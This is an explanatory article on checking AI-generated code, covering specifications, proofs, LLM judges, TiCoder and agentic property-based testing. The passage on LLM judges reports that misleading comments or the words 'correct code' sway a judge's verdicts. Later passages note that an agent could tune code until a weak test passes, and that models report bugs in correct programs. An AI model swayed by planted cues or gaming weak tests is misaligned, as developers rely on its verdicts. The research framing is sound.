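# Combining formal verification with learned checks for AI-generated code

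## Specifications, proofs, tests and learned checks

Formal verification is the use of machine-checked logic to prove that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. The proof holds for every input that the specification covers. For decades, experts had to write proofs largely by hand, so only a few small, critical programs justified the labour. Large language models have changed this, because they write code faster than people can review it and now do much of the proving. But a proof cannot show that the specification matches what the user wanted. A learned check is one whose verdict comes from a trained model. It can assess whether a program satisfies a request written in plain English, but it is sometimes wrong and guarantees nothing. Researchers and companies have begun to combine proofs with learned checks.

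### One request, two meanings

The difficulty shows up in very small programs. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, takes the request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. On one reading, "keep one", the program should keep a single copy of each number, so that [1,2,3,2,4] becomes [1,2,3,4]. On the other, "drop all", it should throw out every number that appears more than once, which leaves [1,3,4]. A language model will typically produce this:

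```python
def remove_duplicates(numbers):
    return list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))
```

The code builds a dictionary with the numbers as its keys. A Python dictionary holds each key once and keeps keys in the order they were first added, so the function returns one copy of each number. If the user wanted to drop every copy of a repeated number, the program runs and looks tidy but returns the wrong list. Lahiri calls this difference between what a user means and what a program does the intent gap.

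Two lines are enough to tell the readings apart:

```python
# nothing in the result was repeated in the input
assert all(numbers.count(n) == 1 for n in result)
# nothing that occurred once has gone missing
assert all(n in result for n in numbers if numbers.count(n) == 1)
```

The list [1,3,4] passes both lines. The list [1,2,3,4] fails the first, because 2 occurs twice in the input.

A statement like this, about what must hold of the result after a function runs, is a postcondition. Its companion, the precondition, states what must hold of the inputs beforehand. The British computer scientist Tony Hoare built a logic on such pairs in 1969, and its basic unit is the Hoare triple, {P} c {Q}: if P holds before the command c runs, and c finishes, then Q holds afterwards. For the "drop all" reading the triple is

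```
{ numbers is a list of integers }
  result = remove_duplicates(numbers)
{ every number in result occurs exactly once in numbers, and
  every number that occurs exactly once in numbers is in result }
```

Hoare's rules reduce the triple to a statement in plain logic. The rule for assignment replaces the variable in the postcondition with the assigned expression. Here the expression is `list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))`, which contains each distinct number of the input once. The second half of the postcondition then holds automatically. The first half becomes the claim that every number in the input occurs exactly once. The precondition doesn't guarantee this, so the proof attempt fails at exactly the point where the two readings differ.

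If the precondition were instead "numbers is a list of integers without repeats", the same code would pass and the proof would be valid. But the proof would be worthless, since it would leave out the only lists on which the readings differ. Because of the words "and c finishes", a program that loops for ever satisfies every triple of this kind, so a full proof of correctness must show separately that the program stops.

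Proving a loop correct also requires an invariant, a statement that holds before the loop starts and after each pass. Suppose a correct "drop all" function goes through the list and copies each number that occurs once. Its invariant is that the result so far contains exactly the visited numbers that occur once in the whole list. When the loop ends, every number has been visited, so the invariant implies the postcondition.

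### Too weak and too strong

A specification is faithful if it accepts exactly the behaviour that the user's request allows. It is too weak if it accepts wrong behaviour and too strong if it rejects correct behaviour. The two lines above are too weak for most purposes. Given [1,2,3,2,4], they accept [4,3,1,1], because they fix neither the order of the result nor how often a number may appear in it. They distinguish the two readings, as Lahiri intended, but a verifier using them alone would certify programs that return such lists.

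Experts overlook such holes. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote in Dafny, a language with a built-in program verifier, for a function that returns the elements two arrays share. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both arrays and forbade repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it because nothing in it requires the result to include the shared elements. Replacing an "implies" with an "if and only if" fixes this. *SpecRL* (2026) points out the extreme case, the postcondition `ensures true`, which Dafny verifies even though it excludes nothing.

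Somebody usually notices when a specification rejects correct outputs, because a correct program fails to verify. A specification that is too weak lets a wrong program pass with a valid proof that it meets the specification.

Papers disagree about which property of a specification to call "soundness" and which to call "completeness". Lahiri and *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) call a specification sound if it accepts all correct behaviour, so an unsound one is too strong. A sound specification accepts only correct behaviour, and an unsound one is too weak, for Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, and in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026). Papers that compare a specification with an existing program instead of with the user's intent also disagree. *SpecRL* follows Lahiri's usage, and *VerusEval*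 (2026) uses the reverse. A claim that a tool writes "sound specifications" is therefore hard to interpret without the definition.

### How much each kind of check covers

There are several ways to check code against a specification, and they differ mainly in how many runs of the program they cover.

A test covers the inputs that somebody chose. If the input is [1,2,3,2,4] and the expected output is [1,3,4], the test exposes the usual code, which keeps one copy of each repeated number instead of removing every copy. A test on [5,1,7], or any other list without repeats, passes either way. A property-based test checks a general rule on many generated inputs. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on how much a language model has to guess, gives the example of testing a sorting function by generating random lists of integers and checking that no element of the output is larger than the next.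 This covers inputs nobody thought of, though still finitely many. The rule is also too weak on its own, since a function that always returns the empty list would pass.

A runtime check covers the runs that actually occur. If the two assertions stay in the deployed function, the first customer whose list contains a repeat gets an error instead of a wrong answer. The check takes computing time on every call (the assertions above recount the whole list for each element), and errors appear only once the program is in use.

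A bounded model checker covers every run up to a set length. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) explain in *ESBMC* that the tool unrolls the program a fixed number of times, k, negates the property, and gives the resulting formula to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula. Any solution is a counterexample. A list of two elements is long enough to violate the "drop all" postcondition, because [0,0] gives [0] even though 0 occurs twice in the input. If the solver establishes that no solution exists, the property holds for all values the program could meet within the bound, but longer runs remain unchecked. An extension called k-induction can turn this bounded result into a proof about all runs by showing that k steps in a row that satisfy the property are always followed by another that does.

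A proof shows that a program meets its specification on every input the specification admits, whereas a test suite shows this only for the inputs it runs. Formally, if R is the set of input–output pairs the specification accepts and p is the program, a proof establishes that (x, p(x)) is in R for every x in the domain of R. Program verifiers such as Dafny, or Verus for Rust, produce such proofs by translating code and specification into logical claims and passing them to a solver. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or a language model writes the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. In *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica 2026), Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, says that only the kernel needs to be trusted and that independent checkers can recheck the same proof. That is true of the checking step, but the full trusted base, meaning everything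 that must be right for the proof to mean what it appears to mean, also includes the specification and the mathematical description of the program.

### What a proof cost before AI

The best-known proof about a complete system is for seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that runs with unrestricted access to the hardware. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C do only what an abstract specification allows, even if the programs running on it are buggy or malicious. The proof connects three layers: the abstract specification, a more detailed executable specification, and the C code. They proved that each layer permits everything the layer below it does.

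The proof of seL4 took about 20 person-years. Eleven were specific to seL4, and nine went into reusable tools and libraries. Designing and writing the kernel had taken 2.2 person-years. In the first of the two proof steps, 80% of the effort went into invariants. The team expected the proof of a second, similar kernel to take only about six person-years, which is still far more than most software projects could afford.

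With that effort, they found 144 defects in the C code, after student projects and a port to another processor had found 16. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the specification. In one place, the code compared a value with NULL where the interrupt hardware returns 0xFF. Some of these mistakes could have crashed the kernel or created a security vulnerability.

Klein and colleagues state that their proof assumes the compiler, hardware, assembly code and start-up code are correct. They also acknowledge that a proof does not guarantee that the specification describes what users expect. But they argue that people have a better chance of spotting mistakes in the specification than in the C code, because it is about a third the size and uses simpler concepts. It took about four person-months to write. *The Specification Spectrum* argues that for a messy real-world application, a complete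 specification is often harder to write than the application itself. Both claims can be true, because a microkernel offers a small set of operations with exact meanings and few business programs do.

AI has reduced the work of proving faster than the work of deciding what to prove. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) report that AI now does much of the proof work and that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, formal models and assumptions. They write for Runtime Verification, a company that sells verification and has an interest in that conclusion, since clients would still hire experts for those parts. But the seL4 figures make the conclusion plausible, because proof took nearly all of the effort there and AI now does much of that work.

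### Checks that come from a trained model

A verifier checks code against a formal specification. It ignores the user's request, comments and the meaning of variable names such as `one_time_customers`, although these usually show what a program is for. Renaming every variable consistently in a program and its specification doesn't affect the proof. An LLM judge, a large language model asked whether code or a specification is right, can also read the request, comments and names. If the request for `remove_duplicates` mentions that the shop wants to write to people who ordered only once, a judge has the evidence it needs to reject the usual code, which keeps one entry for each repeat customer.

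Current judges are fairly accurate on short programs. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) tested six recent models on small Python and Java programs. When asked only for a verdict, the models rejected 3.7% of the correct programs and accepted 1.0% of the buggy ones. False alarms make up a larger share of rejections when bugs are rarer. If 10 of 100 programs were buggy, a judge with these error rates would reject nearly all 10 and about three of the 90 correct ones, so roughly one rejection in four would be a false alarm.

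Earlier figures were much worse, partly because of faulty benchmarks. In one set of Python exercises, the released test code defined its assertions but never called them, so broken programs were labelled "correct" and judges lost marks for rejecting them. When the models also had to explain and fix what they rejected, they appeared to reject 20.3% of correct programs under the original scoring. The figure was 5.9% on the programs left after Farrag's audit, with disputed labels settled. Judges do worse on other kinds of code. Farrag cites a test of twelve current models on hardware designs, in which they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. Model size also matters. In *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge* (2026), the best small open model, without extra training, accepted 36% of incorrect programs.

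A judge that reads names and comments can also be misled by them. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, took correct and incorrect contest solutions in five languages and changed only things that do not affect what a program computes. A false comment about the program's task cut GPT-4o's accuracy on correct Java programs from 86.5% to 59.8%. Adding the words "correct code" at the top cut Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on incorrect Java programs from 84.8% to 65.5%. The newer models Farrag tested make far fewer mistakes, but Farrag planted no misleading comments, so the lower error rates do not show whether newer models still have this weakness.

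Better models make learned checks more accurate, but the checks can still be wrong. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She et al., 2026) calls such checks inductive. An error rate measured on one sample of programs is evidence about similar programs, but it can't guarantee the result in every case, especially one that an attacker has prepared. The paper reports a similar pattern in agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a booking system. On one benchmark, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of runs that broke a safety or security rule from 52% to 20%, which is a large improvement but not enough for a company that needs a particular action never to happen.

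### Semantic guardrails

A semantic guardrail is a check on what code means or is for, and it can stop the code or send it back. The term has no settled definition, and "guardrail" alone is used more broadly. In *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025), a guardrail is a filter that accepts or rejects a language model's output, mainly to block harmful text. *LEANGUARD* (2026) presents a runtime monitor, written in Lean, that decides whether an agent may make a given change to a database or an account. In *AppLooper* (2026), a system for building applications, a guardrail is a requirement that the application's owner has confirmed, such as sending reminders before deadlines. Lahiri uses the word for tests aimed at the ambiguous points of a request.

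What a semantic guardrail asserts can take several forms:

- An expected output: `remove_duplicates([1,2,3,2,4])` must return [1,3,4].
- A general property, such as the rule that no number in the result occurs twice in the input.
- A condition that must hold before an action. Hong and colleagues quote an airline's rule that an agent cannot help if the customer has already flown any part of the trip.
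- A limit on effects, meaning what the code may change. A function that empties the caller's list and then returns an empty list passes both of the assertions given earlier, because by the time they run there is nothing left to count. A rule that the function must leave its input alone excludes it.
- The absence of anything the user did not ask for. In *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (2026), leading models that had to carry on from a developer's edit changed 3.5 lines unnecessarily on average.

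Fixed rules work well for much of this list. Hong and colleagues reviewed the requirements in three benchmarks for agents with a narrow job and judged that ordinary program logic could enforce 74% of them, nearly always with a simple check. The last form is harder to cover with rules. A verifier can confirm that a function touches no memory outside a given list, but nobody can write down in advance every needless thing a program might do, and whether an extra line is needless depends on the request. A learned check may be the only automatic check available for this form.

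### From the request to the running program

A proof can assure a user that a program does what they asked only if three links hold, and each can fail on its own.

No proof can show that a specification matches the user's request, because the request is not a formal object and only the user can settle what it meant. The available methods provide evidence instead. With the tool TiCoder, users approve or reject sample tests. Agarwal and colleagues ran model-written specifications against known right and wrong answers and caught many errors that an LLM judge had missed.

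Proofs are at their strongest when showing that code meets its specification. Tests, runtime checks and bounded checking are substitutes that take less effort. However, a proof may establish something easier than intended, as with the triple for lists without repeats.

The remaining link is between the formal model, which is the mathematical description the tool proves things about, and the program that runs. The seL4 team translated their C code into logic by fixed rules and then had to trust the compiler and the processor. Newer projects often ask a language model to read the code and write the formal model. Tolmach and Klaus warn that a formal model written this way can leave out an error path, or the possibility that a function calls back into the code that called it, and every proof about the model will still succeed.

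## TiCoder: asking users to approve tests of what they meant

Only the user can settle what a request meant, so one way to check a program against it is to ask the user. TiCoder, a research tool from Microsoft, has a language model write many programs for the same request, finds inputs for which their outputs differ, and asks the user whether a particular result is right. The user doesn't read code or write a specification. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2022) describes the first version, which was built around Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code.

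Lahiri later used the name "intent formalization" for turning an informal request into something a machine can check. The options range from tests, which take the least effort, through runtime assertions and contracts for a program verifier, to small special-purpose languages whose specifications are complete enough for a compiler to generate the program. 3DGen used language models to translate the prose standards for 20 network formats into such a language, and the language's compiler produced verified code for reading them. TiCoder uses tests and aims to get as much as possible out of a few of them.

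### How TiCoder chooses its questions

The procedure has six steps:

1. A language model writes candidate programs and, separately, tests. Lahiri and colleagues asked for 100 programs and 50 tests per problem. No program exists yet when the model writes the tests, so the prompt contains the function with an empty body.
2. TiCoder runs each test input through every candidate and adds a test for each result that comes out. Models often write a sensible input with the wrong expected output. After this step, if any candidate handles the input correctly, the pool contains a correct test for it.
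3. Each test gets a score for how evenly it splits the candidates. If some pass and others fail, the score is the smaller number divided by the larger. Candidates that crash don't count.
4. The user sees the test with the highest score and answers "yes", "no" or "undefined". The last answer is for inputs the function was never meant to handle, such as the square root of −4.
5. After a "yes", TiCoder discards every candidate that fails the test. After a "no", it discards every candidate that passes. "Undefined" changes nothing.
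6. TiCoder ranks the remaining candidates by how many of the generated tests they pass, then asks the next question or stops. It returns the ranked programs together with the approved tests, which the user can keep to check later versions.

An even split is best because either answer then removes about half the candidates.

Lahiri gives the example of a request to find the shared elements of two lists. A model could reasonably write programs that behave in any of these ways:

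| What the program returns | `[1,2,3]` and `[2,3,4]` | `[1,2,2]` and `[2,2,3]` | `[1,2,2]` and `[2,3]` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each shared number once (a set) | `[2,3]` | `[2]` | `[2]` |
| As many copies as the lists have in common (a multiset) | `[2,3]` | `[2,2]` | `[2]` |
| Every item of the first list that occurs in the second | `[2,3]` | `[2,2]` | `[2,2]` |

The user in Lahiri's example approves the test `common([1,2,3],[2,3,4]) == [2,3]`, but all three programs pass it, so its score is 0 and the approval rules out none of them. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) notes that an example that both readings satisfy doesn't settle the choice between them, and that people who write examples by hand have no step that would reveal this.

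The test `common([1,2,2],[2,2,3]) == [2,2]` does better, with a score of 1/2, because two programs pass it and one fails. Lahiri's user answers "no", so TiCoder discards both programs that keep repeats, and the result must be a set. If the user had answered "yes", TiCoder would have discarded only the set program and needed the inputs in the last column to separate the other two.

A "no" from the user shows only that `[2,2]` is wrong, so a faulty program that returned an empty list for those inputs would remain a candidate. A second version of TiCoder therefore also asks for the correct output. If the user types `[2]`, this rules out the faulty program too.

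### How much the questions help on benchmarks

Lahiri and colleagues tested TiCoder on two sets of short Python problems, MBPP and HumanEval. On MBPP, the first program offered was correct for 48% of problems with Codex alone, 71% after one question and 86% after five. On HumanEval, the figures were 30%, 55% and 84%. When they asked about randomly chosen tests instead of the highest-scoring ones, the figures after five questions were only 72% on MBPP and 58% on HumanEval, so much of the benefit depends on choosing the right test to ask about.

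Some of the gain doesn't need a user. CodeT, which favours programs and tests that agree with one another, reached 64% on MBPP and 59% on HumanEval without asking the user anything. On HumanEval, that is better than TiCoder with one question but worse than TiCoder with two (69%), so CodeT is the fairer baseline for judging what the user's answers add.

In these experiments, the benchmark's own solution answered each question in place of a person, so every answer was right. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) used the same arrangement with newer models in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* and describe the results as an upper bound. One question raised GPT-4's accuracy on MBPP from 67% to 82%, and five raised it to 84%. Further questions could not have helped much, because TiCoder can only select from the programs the model has written, and for 13% of the problems none of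 GPT-4's hundred programs was correct.

Some questions did not help TiCoder rule out any candidate programs. For one MBPP problem, which involves counting zeros in a list, the highest-scoring test used an empty list as input. Of 80 distinct candidates, 8 passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed. The benchmark's solution also divides by zero on an empty list, so the simulated user answered "undefined" and TiCoder discarded nothing.

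### The study with 15 programmers

Fakhoury and colleagues also ran a small experiment with people. Lahiri describes the participants as 15 professional developers, but the study's table lists six from industry and nine from academia. Each participant had up to 15 minutes for each of three tasks. Each task came with five programs, one correct and four containing mistakes that GPT-3.5 had made. The participant had to say which program, if any, was correct.

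Each participant used three assistants, one per task, and the researchers rotated the pairings so that no assistant was always paired with the easy task. The first assistant displayed all five programs. The second showed two tests for the participant to pass or fail, then removed the programs that contradicted the answers. The third showed the same test inputs but had the participant supply the outputs.

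| | No questions | Pass or fail | Supply the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Cognitive load (0–100, self-reported) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Average time in seconds | 328 | 284 | 254 |

The rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant (p = 0.001), as were both reductions in cognitive load. The rise to 64% and the differences in time were not.

Having fewer programs to read can't explain most of the improvement. Correct answers to the tests still left three or four programs, so a participant who guessed would have gone from a one-in-five chance to one in three at best. The tests probably helped people understand the task too. One task involved an "increasing contiguous subsequence", and participants without tests struggled to ask about it until they made up their own example.

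The result is encouraging, but the study's conditions favoured TiCoder. The researchers chose the programs in advance and made sure each test would catch at least one faulty program. The tasks were three short functions, and participants could not edit the code or reword the request. The researchers told participants what the program should do and answered their questions. The study therefore shows that tests help people recognise a program that fits a known purpose. It didn't examine whether tests help people who are still vague about what they want, as people often are when they ask an AI system for software.

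It also showed how a user's wrong answer can eliminate the correct program. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For `[1,2,4,6]` the answer is 0. Everyone who saw the test with the output 0 correctly approved it, but half of those who had to supply the output wrote 3. TiCoder then discarded every program that returned 0, including the only correct one, so these participants could succeed only by saying that none of the programs was right. Fakhoury and colleagues conclude that users need a way to skip questions they are unsure about.

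Asking users to approve or reject a test looks safer than asking them to supply the output, but that may be partly because the proposed output in this case was correct. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that if the model had proposed 3, some participants might have approved it. On another task, both proposed outputs were wrong and all the participants who judged them noticed, but these were easy cases, such as whether "Hello_world" consists only of lowercase letters and an underscore.

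### Misreadings that every candidate shares

TiCoder looks for tests on which the candidate programs disagree, so it is weakest when the model misreads a request the same way every time. Suppose the user wants every repeated number removed entirely, but all 100 programs keep one copy. Each test then passes on all the programs or fails on all of them, so every test scores 0 and TiCoder doesn't favor tests that contain a repeated number. If such a test comes up by chance and the user rejects the result, all the candidates are eliminated, which shows that none was right. If the tests contain no repeats, the user approves them and the wrong programs remain, even though the user appears to have confirmed them.

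*When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) shows that agreement between a specification and a program depends heavily on whether they come from separate readings of the source text. One language model turned the numerical entry conditions of clinical trials into a Dafny specification, and another wrote a program for the same conditions. When both models received the same list of facts, already extracted from the text, the program met the specification at the first attempt in 50 of 52 cases. Any mistake in that list would have reached both models, so their agreement could not reveal it. When the two sides read the original text separately, they agreed in only 59% of cases, even with the same model in both roles. The instructions account for some of the difference, since one side had to follow the wording literally and the other had to infer the clinical intent. TiCoder's candidates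 come from one model and one prompt, so their agreement is weak evidence that the reading is right. Using several models or differently worded prompts would probably expose more misreadings, but not those they all share.

### Asking in words, and asking about whole projects

Other tools ask questions in ordinary language instead of showing tests. According to *A Survey on Code Generation with LLM-based Agents* (2025), ClarifyGPT also generates several programs, treats inconsistency between them as a sign that the request is ambiguous, and then asks the user a question. A question can cover a choice that is hard to express as an input and an output, such as who may cancel an order.

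Models from 2025 asked too few questions when left to decide for themselves. In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) deleted one to three necessary details from each of 419 programming problems and let models ask for them before writing code. The problems needed about 1.6 questions on average, but GPT-5 asked 0.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.3. GPT-5 solved 41% of the problems this way, compared with 53% when it had the full text. Letting Claude Sonnet 4.5 reason at length before answering did not make it ask more. This is an argument for TiCoder's approach, which compares programs to find out when a question is needed and doesn't rely on the model to notice that something is missing.

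Newer models do much better when instructed to ask questions. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 100 software projects based on paid jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The model questioned a simulated client until it was ready to start, then built the software without further help. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the projects without asking anything, 49% after asking questions, and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. GPT-6 Astra completed 67% after asking questions, the most of any model. The client was a language model, and a second one checked its replies, so real clients who forget things or change their minds would probably be harder to work with.

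Models sometimes misunderstand a requirement even after the client has fully explained it. Li and colleagues later quizzed the models and found that they answered wrongly on 3% to 6% of such requirements. An approved test has an advantage here because a computer runs it, so no model has to interpret it again.

But TiCoder's way of finding tests doesn't extend easily to projects of this size. It would have to generate dozens of versions of the whole program and run them all to find where they differ. Lahiri lists this as an open problem, along with changes to existing software. A user who asks to "add caching" doesn't mention the hundreds of things the program already does, but expects them to stay the same. The existing code and tests are part of what the user means, and new specifications have to fit with them. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* adds that TiCoder doesn't carry approved tests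 over to the next task, so a user may have to settle the same question again.

### Postconditions written by language models

Approving a postcondition specifies far more of a function's intended behavior than approving a test, because a postcondition applies to every input. In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) asked language models to write postconditions from the comments that describe a function.

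They scored each postcondition in two ways, using a reference program r known to be right and a set T of test inputs. The first score checks that the postcondition isn't too strong. It must accept the reference program's result, r(i), for every input i in T. The second measures how far it is from being too weak:

```
             faulty programs c for which the postcondition
             rejects c(i) on at least one input i in T
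strength  =  ---------------------------------------------
                         all faulty programs
```

The postcondition `true` passes the first check and scores 0 on the second. Endres and colleagues got the faulty programs from GPT-3.5, using both its failed attempts at each problem and programs it wrote when asked to include a mistake. They wanted the kinds of errors that models make, instead of the single swapped operators that traditional tools insert.

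GPT-4's postconditions were correct more often when they described less of a function's behaviour, but they then rejected fewer faulty programs. On 164 Python problems, 63% were correct when GPT-4 tried to describe the whole function, and the correct ones rejected 85% of the faulty programs on average. When the prompt asked for only one aspect of the behaviour, 77% were correct, and these rejected 52%. Checks on the type of the result, for example that it is a whole number, were the most common and the least useful. They appeared in nearly half of the postconditions that the researchers examined by hand and rejected about a quarter of the faulty programs.

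Endres and colleagues then tested the postconditions on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from Java projects. The postconditions caught 64 of the 525 bugs they could use, or about one in eight. In one of the 64, a function that prints help text produced lines longer than the maximum width given in its comment. From the comment alone, GPT-4 wrote a postcondition requiring every line to be no longer than `width`, and the faulty function violated it.

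"One in eight" combines the results of two models and two prompts, with ten postconditions per function from each combination. The best single combination caught 47 bugs, or 9%. A postcondition counted as a catch if it passed all the tests on the repaired function and failed at least one on the faulty function. A developer who doesn't know about the bug has no repaired function to compare with. Even in the best set-up, only 39% of GPT-4's postconditions compiled and passed all the tests on the repaired code, so the developer would also have to deal with many broken or wrong assertions. The experiment shows that GPT-4 could sometimes use the information in comments to expose real bugs, but not that a developer could have found 64 bugs this way with reasonable effort.

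Endres and colleagues also compared their method with Daikon, an older tool that runs a program many times and reports conditions that held on every run. They ran Daikon only on the 101 bugs that their own method or another tool, TOGA, had already caught, so nobody knows how many of the remaining 424 it would have found. Daikon produced postconditions that separated the faulty version from the repaired one for only three bugs, and only one of these postconditions was valid in general. One of the others was that a function in a mathematics library always returns roughly 1.00002 or 1.5, because those were the values in the test runs. For the same function, GPT-4 wrote that the result can't be negative, which is true and exposes the bug.

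Daikon infers a specification from what the program does, so a mistake that appears in every observed run becomes part of the specification. Better engineering would not fix this, but a language model that reads the comment has a separate source of information about what the program should do.

### Testing a specification with wrong answers

Generating faulty programs takes effort, and assertions of this kind have to be simple enough to run. Dafny specifications often cover all integers, which no program can check one by one. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, proposed a method that needs only tests. A specification should accept the correct output of each test and reject the same output after a small alteration, such as dropping an element from a list or flipping true to false. Its strength score is the share of altered outputs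 it rejects. To check an output, Lahiri replaced the body of the function with that fixed output and used the Dafny verifier to try to prove that it meets the specification.

This is how the hole came to light in GPT-4's specification for shared elements, which experts had rated "strong" although an empty list satisfies it. Its two conditions were:

```dafny
// every element of the result is in both arrays
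ensures forall x :: x in result ==> InArray(a, x) && InArray(b, x)
// no element of the result occurs twice
ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |result| ==> result[i] != result[j]
```

For the arrays [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10], the right result is [4,5], and the specification accepts it. It rejects the altered result [6], because 6 is missing from the second array. But it also accepts [4] and [5], each of which leaves out a shared element. The overall score was 0.6. The repair changes the first `==>` ("implies") to `<==>`:

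```dafny
// an element is in the result if and only if it is in both arrays
ensures forall x :: x in result <==> InArray(a, x) && InArray(b, x)
```

Now [4] fails, because 5 is in both arrays and missing from the result.

Lahiri found at least two more specifications labeled "strong" that were too weak. One was for a program that finds the largest difference between any two elements of a list. It only required the result to be at least as large as every difference, so a program that always returned an enormous number would have satisfied it. For most of the other specifications, the scores agreed with the experts' labels.

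The method worked on 64 of the 153 specifications in the collection. Many of the failures came from the simple script that read the files, but some were more fundamental. For example, Dafny has trouble applying recursive definitions to concrete lists, and sometimes can't prove a true statement. A failed proof therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the specification rejects an output. Lahiri reduced this risk by testing altered outputs only after Dafny had completed the proof for the correct ones, since the two proofs differ in a single value.

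An altered output can also be correct by accident. For the shared-elements request, [5,4] is as good an answer as [4,5], so a faithful specification accepts it and would score lower if [5,4] were among the altered outputs. The score is therefore a fraction rather than a pass or fail.

In *MutDafny*, Amaral and Mendes (2025) later altered the program instead of the output. If Dafny still verifies a program after someone has inserted a fault, the specification may be too weak to rule out that fault. They ran their tool on 794 Dafny programs, examined some of the undetected faults by hand, and found five weak specifications in real projects. Their approach needs a finished, verified program, whereas Lahiri's method can reject a bad specification before anyone has written the code. Lahiri's method could start from tests that a user has approved in TiCoder.

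Those tests have to be correct, though. In three cases, errors in the tests caused Lahiri's check to reject specifications that experts had rated "strong". Whoever copied the tests into Dafny had entered the cube of 5 as 25.

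## Agents that infer a program's properties and test them

TiCoder finds out what a program should do by asking the user. With existing software there is often nobody to ask, but function names, comments and calls from other code give evidence of a function's purpose. For example, a function called `slice_dictionary`, which splits a dictionary into chunks, should not lose any entries, even if nobody wrote that down. Programmers call such a rule an implicit invariant. "Invariant" here means anything that should always hold, a broader sense than in a proof about a loop.

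*Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (Engler, Chen and colleagues, 2001) extracted rules of this kind from source code automatically and looked for contradictions. For example, if one line reads from the address stored in a pointer and the next checks whether the pointer is empty, the programmer evidently believed the pointer was valid in the first line but thought it might not be in the second. At least one of the two lines is worth checking. This method works without documentation, but only for rules that leave such traces in the code. A language model can also read the documentation and draw on general knowledge of subjects such as statistics and calendars.

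### How the agent works

Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, built an agent that infers what rules a program should obey and then tests them. It consists of a long prompt for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the user points it at a Python function, file or module. The prompt sets out six steps:

1. Work out whether the target is a function, a file or a module.
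2. Read the function's signature, its docstring (the description at the top of the function), its source code and the code that calls it.
3. Propose properties that this evidence supports.
4. Write them as property-based tests with the Python library Hypothesis.
5. Run the tests and review the results.
6. Write a bug report with the test, the failing input, a short script that reproduces the failure and, if possible, a patch.

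Most of the rules suggested in the prompt can be tested without knowing the right answer for any input. For example, encoding a value and decoding it again should return the original, whatever the encoded form looks like. Filtering a list should never make it longer. The sine of π − x should equal the sine of x.

The prompt tells the agent to test only behavior that the code's documentation or its use by other code supports. The agent also has to find out which inputs a function expects. If every caller checks data before passing it to the function, a failure on unchecked data is a false alarm.

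When a test fails, the agent checks whether the failure is repeatable, whether a real user might supply that input, and whether the code is really meant to satisfy the property. If the failure looks like a false alarm, the agent rewrites the test. It also reviews tests that pass, because a test can pass without checking anything. In a companion article, *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz and colleagues describe a run in which the agent noticed it had wrapped a whole test in a block that caught every error. Without the block, the test failed and the agent found a bug.

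The language model therefore proposes what the code should do, and running the code shows whether it does. A failing input is much stronger evidence than a model's opinion alone, because a developer can run it and see what happens. Farrag's judges rejected few correct programs when they gave a single verdict. But *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Mahon, 2026) found that when models searched the same program for bugs repeatedly, they consistently reported bugs in programs that had none. They also damaged correct programs at a higher rate than they repaired faulty ones.

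### Negative numbers from numpy.random.wald

The agent's best-known find is in NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical work. The function `numpy.random.wald` draws random numbers from the Wald distribution, which describes, among other things, how long a randomly drifting quantity takes to reach a given level. Such a time can't be negative. The agent knew this from mathematics, read the function's documentation and existing tests, and wrote a test that looked roughly like this:

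```python
@given(mean=st.floats(1e8, 1e15), scale=st.floats(0.1, 10.0))
def test_wald(mean, scale):
    draws = numpy.random.wald(mean, scale, size=1000)
    assert all(d >= 0 for d in draws)
```

The first line makes Hypothesis choose a mean between 10⁸ and 10¹⁵ and a scale between 0.1 and 10. For each pair, the test draws a thousand numbers and checks that none is negative. The test failed with a mean of 10⁸ and a scale of about 1.1.

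The agent identified the bug correctly, but its proposed repair was wrong. Its report suggested checking each number after the calculation and replacing negative ones with 0, or possibly drawing again. Maaz and colleagues traced the fault to a step that subtracts two large, nearly equal numbers. A computer keeps only about 16 significant digits, so rounding errors can exceed a small difference. In Python, for example, `(1e16 + 1) - 1e16` gives 0 instead of 1. The same error distorts the numbers that stay positive, which the agent's patch would have left unchanged. The researchers rearranged the formula to avoid this problem, which cut the relative error by nearly ten orders of magnitude, and NumPy's maintainers accepted that version.

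The bad patch would have passed the agent's own test. The test requires every number to be at least 0, and the patch returns exactly 0, a value the Wald distribution never produces. This rule exposed the bug, but it is far too weak as a specification of `wald` because it leaves out how the numbers should be distributed. An agent that kept changing the code until this test passed could have stopped at the wrong repair.

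### Results on 100 Python packages

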